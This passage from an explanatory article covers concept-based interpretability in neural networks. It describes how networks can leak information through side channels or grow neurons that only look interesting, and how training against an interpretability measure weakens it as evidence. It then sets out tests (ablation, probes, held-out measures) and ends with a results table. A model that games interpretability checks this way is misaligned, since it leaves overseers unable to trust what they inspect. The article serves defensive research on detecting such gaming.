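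The trade-off was much worse when the networks had to add two handwritten digits and the upper part was too simple. These models could be accurate or rely on the concepts, but not both. A linear step has the same problem with any answer that depends on a combination of concepts, such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". The side channel can supply the combination that the linear step can't compute.

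The score assumes that the concept neurons themselves don't leak. A network trained not to use its side channel could move the same information into the decimals of neuron 17, and its SIS would rise. Training against the side channel therefore makes it more important to check the concept neurons for leakage.

### Neurons "designed to look interesting"

Leakage and side channels support a concern that an ARC researcher raised in the ELK discussion, in reply to the proposal for diamond and robber neurons. The researcher argued that if the loss simply rewarded whatever people found interesting, the network would have neurons "designed to look interesting". The reward would have to require that the neurons take part in the computation, and nobody had a good definition of taking part.

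In the vault example, the network could add a diamond neuron that matches every label but that nothing else in the network depends on. The researcher allowed that the proposal might work if the people inspecting the network were skilled enough. But its success would then depend mostly on their skill, and any definition of interpretability that one could write down at the time would have easy counterexamples.

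The harder case is when a network's most efficient method is alien to people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. People might add the numbers and carry. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. A training penalty that encouraged a "carry" neuron might have produced one while the network continued to use waves to do the addition.

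The ARC researcher wrote that ruling this out in general would require showing that for every alien model there is an understandable one that performs equally well and is about as complex. Experiments with dogs and birds can't establish that.

### Training on the measure

The reply is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes weaker evidence once someone optimises for it. Suppose that in ordinary networks, 90% of real dog neurons pass a match test and only 5% of unreliable ones do. If the two kinds are equally common, a neuron that passes has a 95% chance of being real. If training then rewards passing and the rates become 95% and 80%, more neurons pass, but the chance that a passing neuron is real falls to 54%.

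A measure that training didn't reward can still separate the two kinds. In Concept-Monitor's larger network, the count of interpretable neurons showed a problem that the anchor distance did not show.

Such a measure must also be kept out of tuning, because using it to choose λ is a mild form of training on it. Its errors should differ from those of the measure used in training. If CLIP both supplies the concepts during training and labels the neurons afterwards, the labels can repeat the mistakes made in training instead of revealing them. The same caution applies to networks trained on corrected concept values, because training partly rewarded their response to corrections.

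### Testing neuron 17

To check whether neuron 17 means "dog", as its label says, an engineer can start by changing its value. If the label is right, raising the value on a picture without a dog should change the model's answer as a real dog would, and correcting the value when the neuron has missed a dog should improve the answer.

Ablating neuron 17, which is labelled "dog", shows whether the network needs it to recognise dogs. If the network also gets worse at recognising aeroplanes, the neuron was carrying other information as well.

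The engineer can look for extra information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the breed from the neuron's exact value. In the example with four breeds, a probe given only the true label "dog" could reach 25% accuracy on dog pictures, while one given the leaky neuron's value could reach 100%. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes, so the network may never use the information a probe finds. Rounding the neuron's value to 0 or 1 helps to check whether the network uses it, because the network's answers should stay the same if it ignores the finer values.

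New data should separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A "fish" neuron that did this could match every label in the collection, and only pictures of fish in water would reveal the mistake. For the diamond neuron, people would have to stage thefts with a fake picture in front of the camera, though they can stage only the tricks they think of. Someone who knows that the diamond is gone would then have to label these examples.

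Finally, the engineer can score the neuron with a measure that training didn't use, such as IoU for a neuron trained on cos cubed.

Concept bottlenecks have faced more of these tests than the other methods, which is partly why they have more recorded failures.

| Method | Passed | Failed or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 | Corrections did slight harm at low λ; single neurons predicted severity better than their true labels could |
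| Concept-Monitor | More interpretable neurons on new images in ResNet-18 | Fewer in ResNet-50 |
| Concept whitening | Images of different concepts became easier to separate | Axes revealed concepts assigned to other axes |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Deleting "red" left other colours intact in the best runs | Deletion was less reliable in other runs |
| Part detectors (Zhang, Wu and Zhu) | Peaks fell more consistently on the same spot, a measure that the mask can't inflate | Some neurons responded to fragments without a name |
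| MonoLoss | Class purity rose in all 12 autoencoder tests | A "horse" neuron in a fine-tuned network missed at least nine in ten horses |
| Side-channel models with the SIS penalty | Corrections had more effect, and answers depended less on unnamed neurons | Models with a linear upper part lost much of their accuracy when adding digits |
| Steerling-8B | Changing a concept's strength changes the word scores by a known amount | The 84% contribution from concepts includes those that nobody named in advance |
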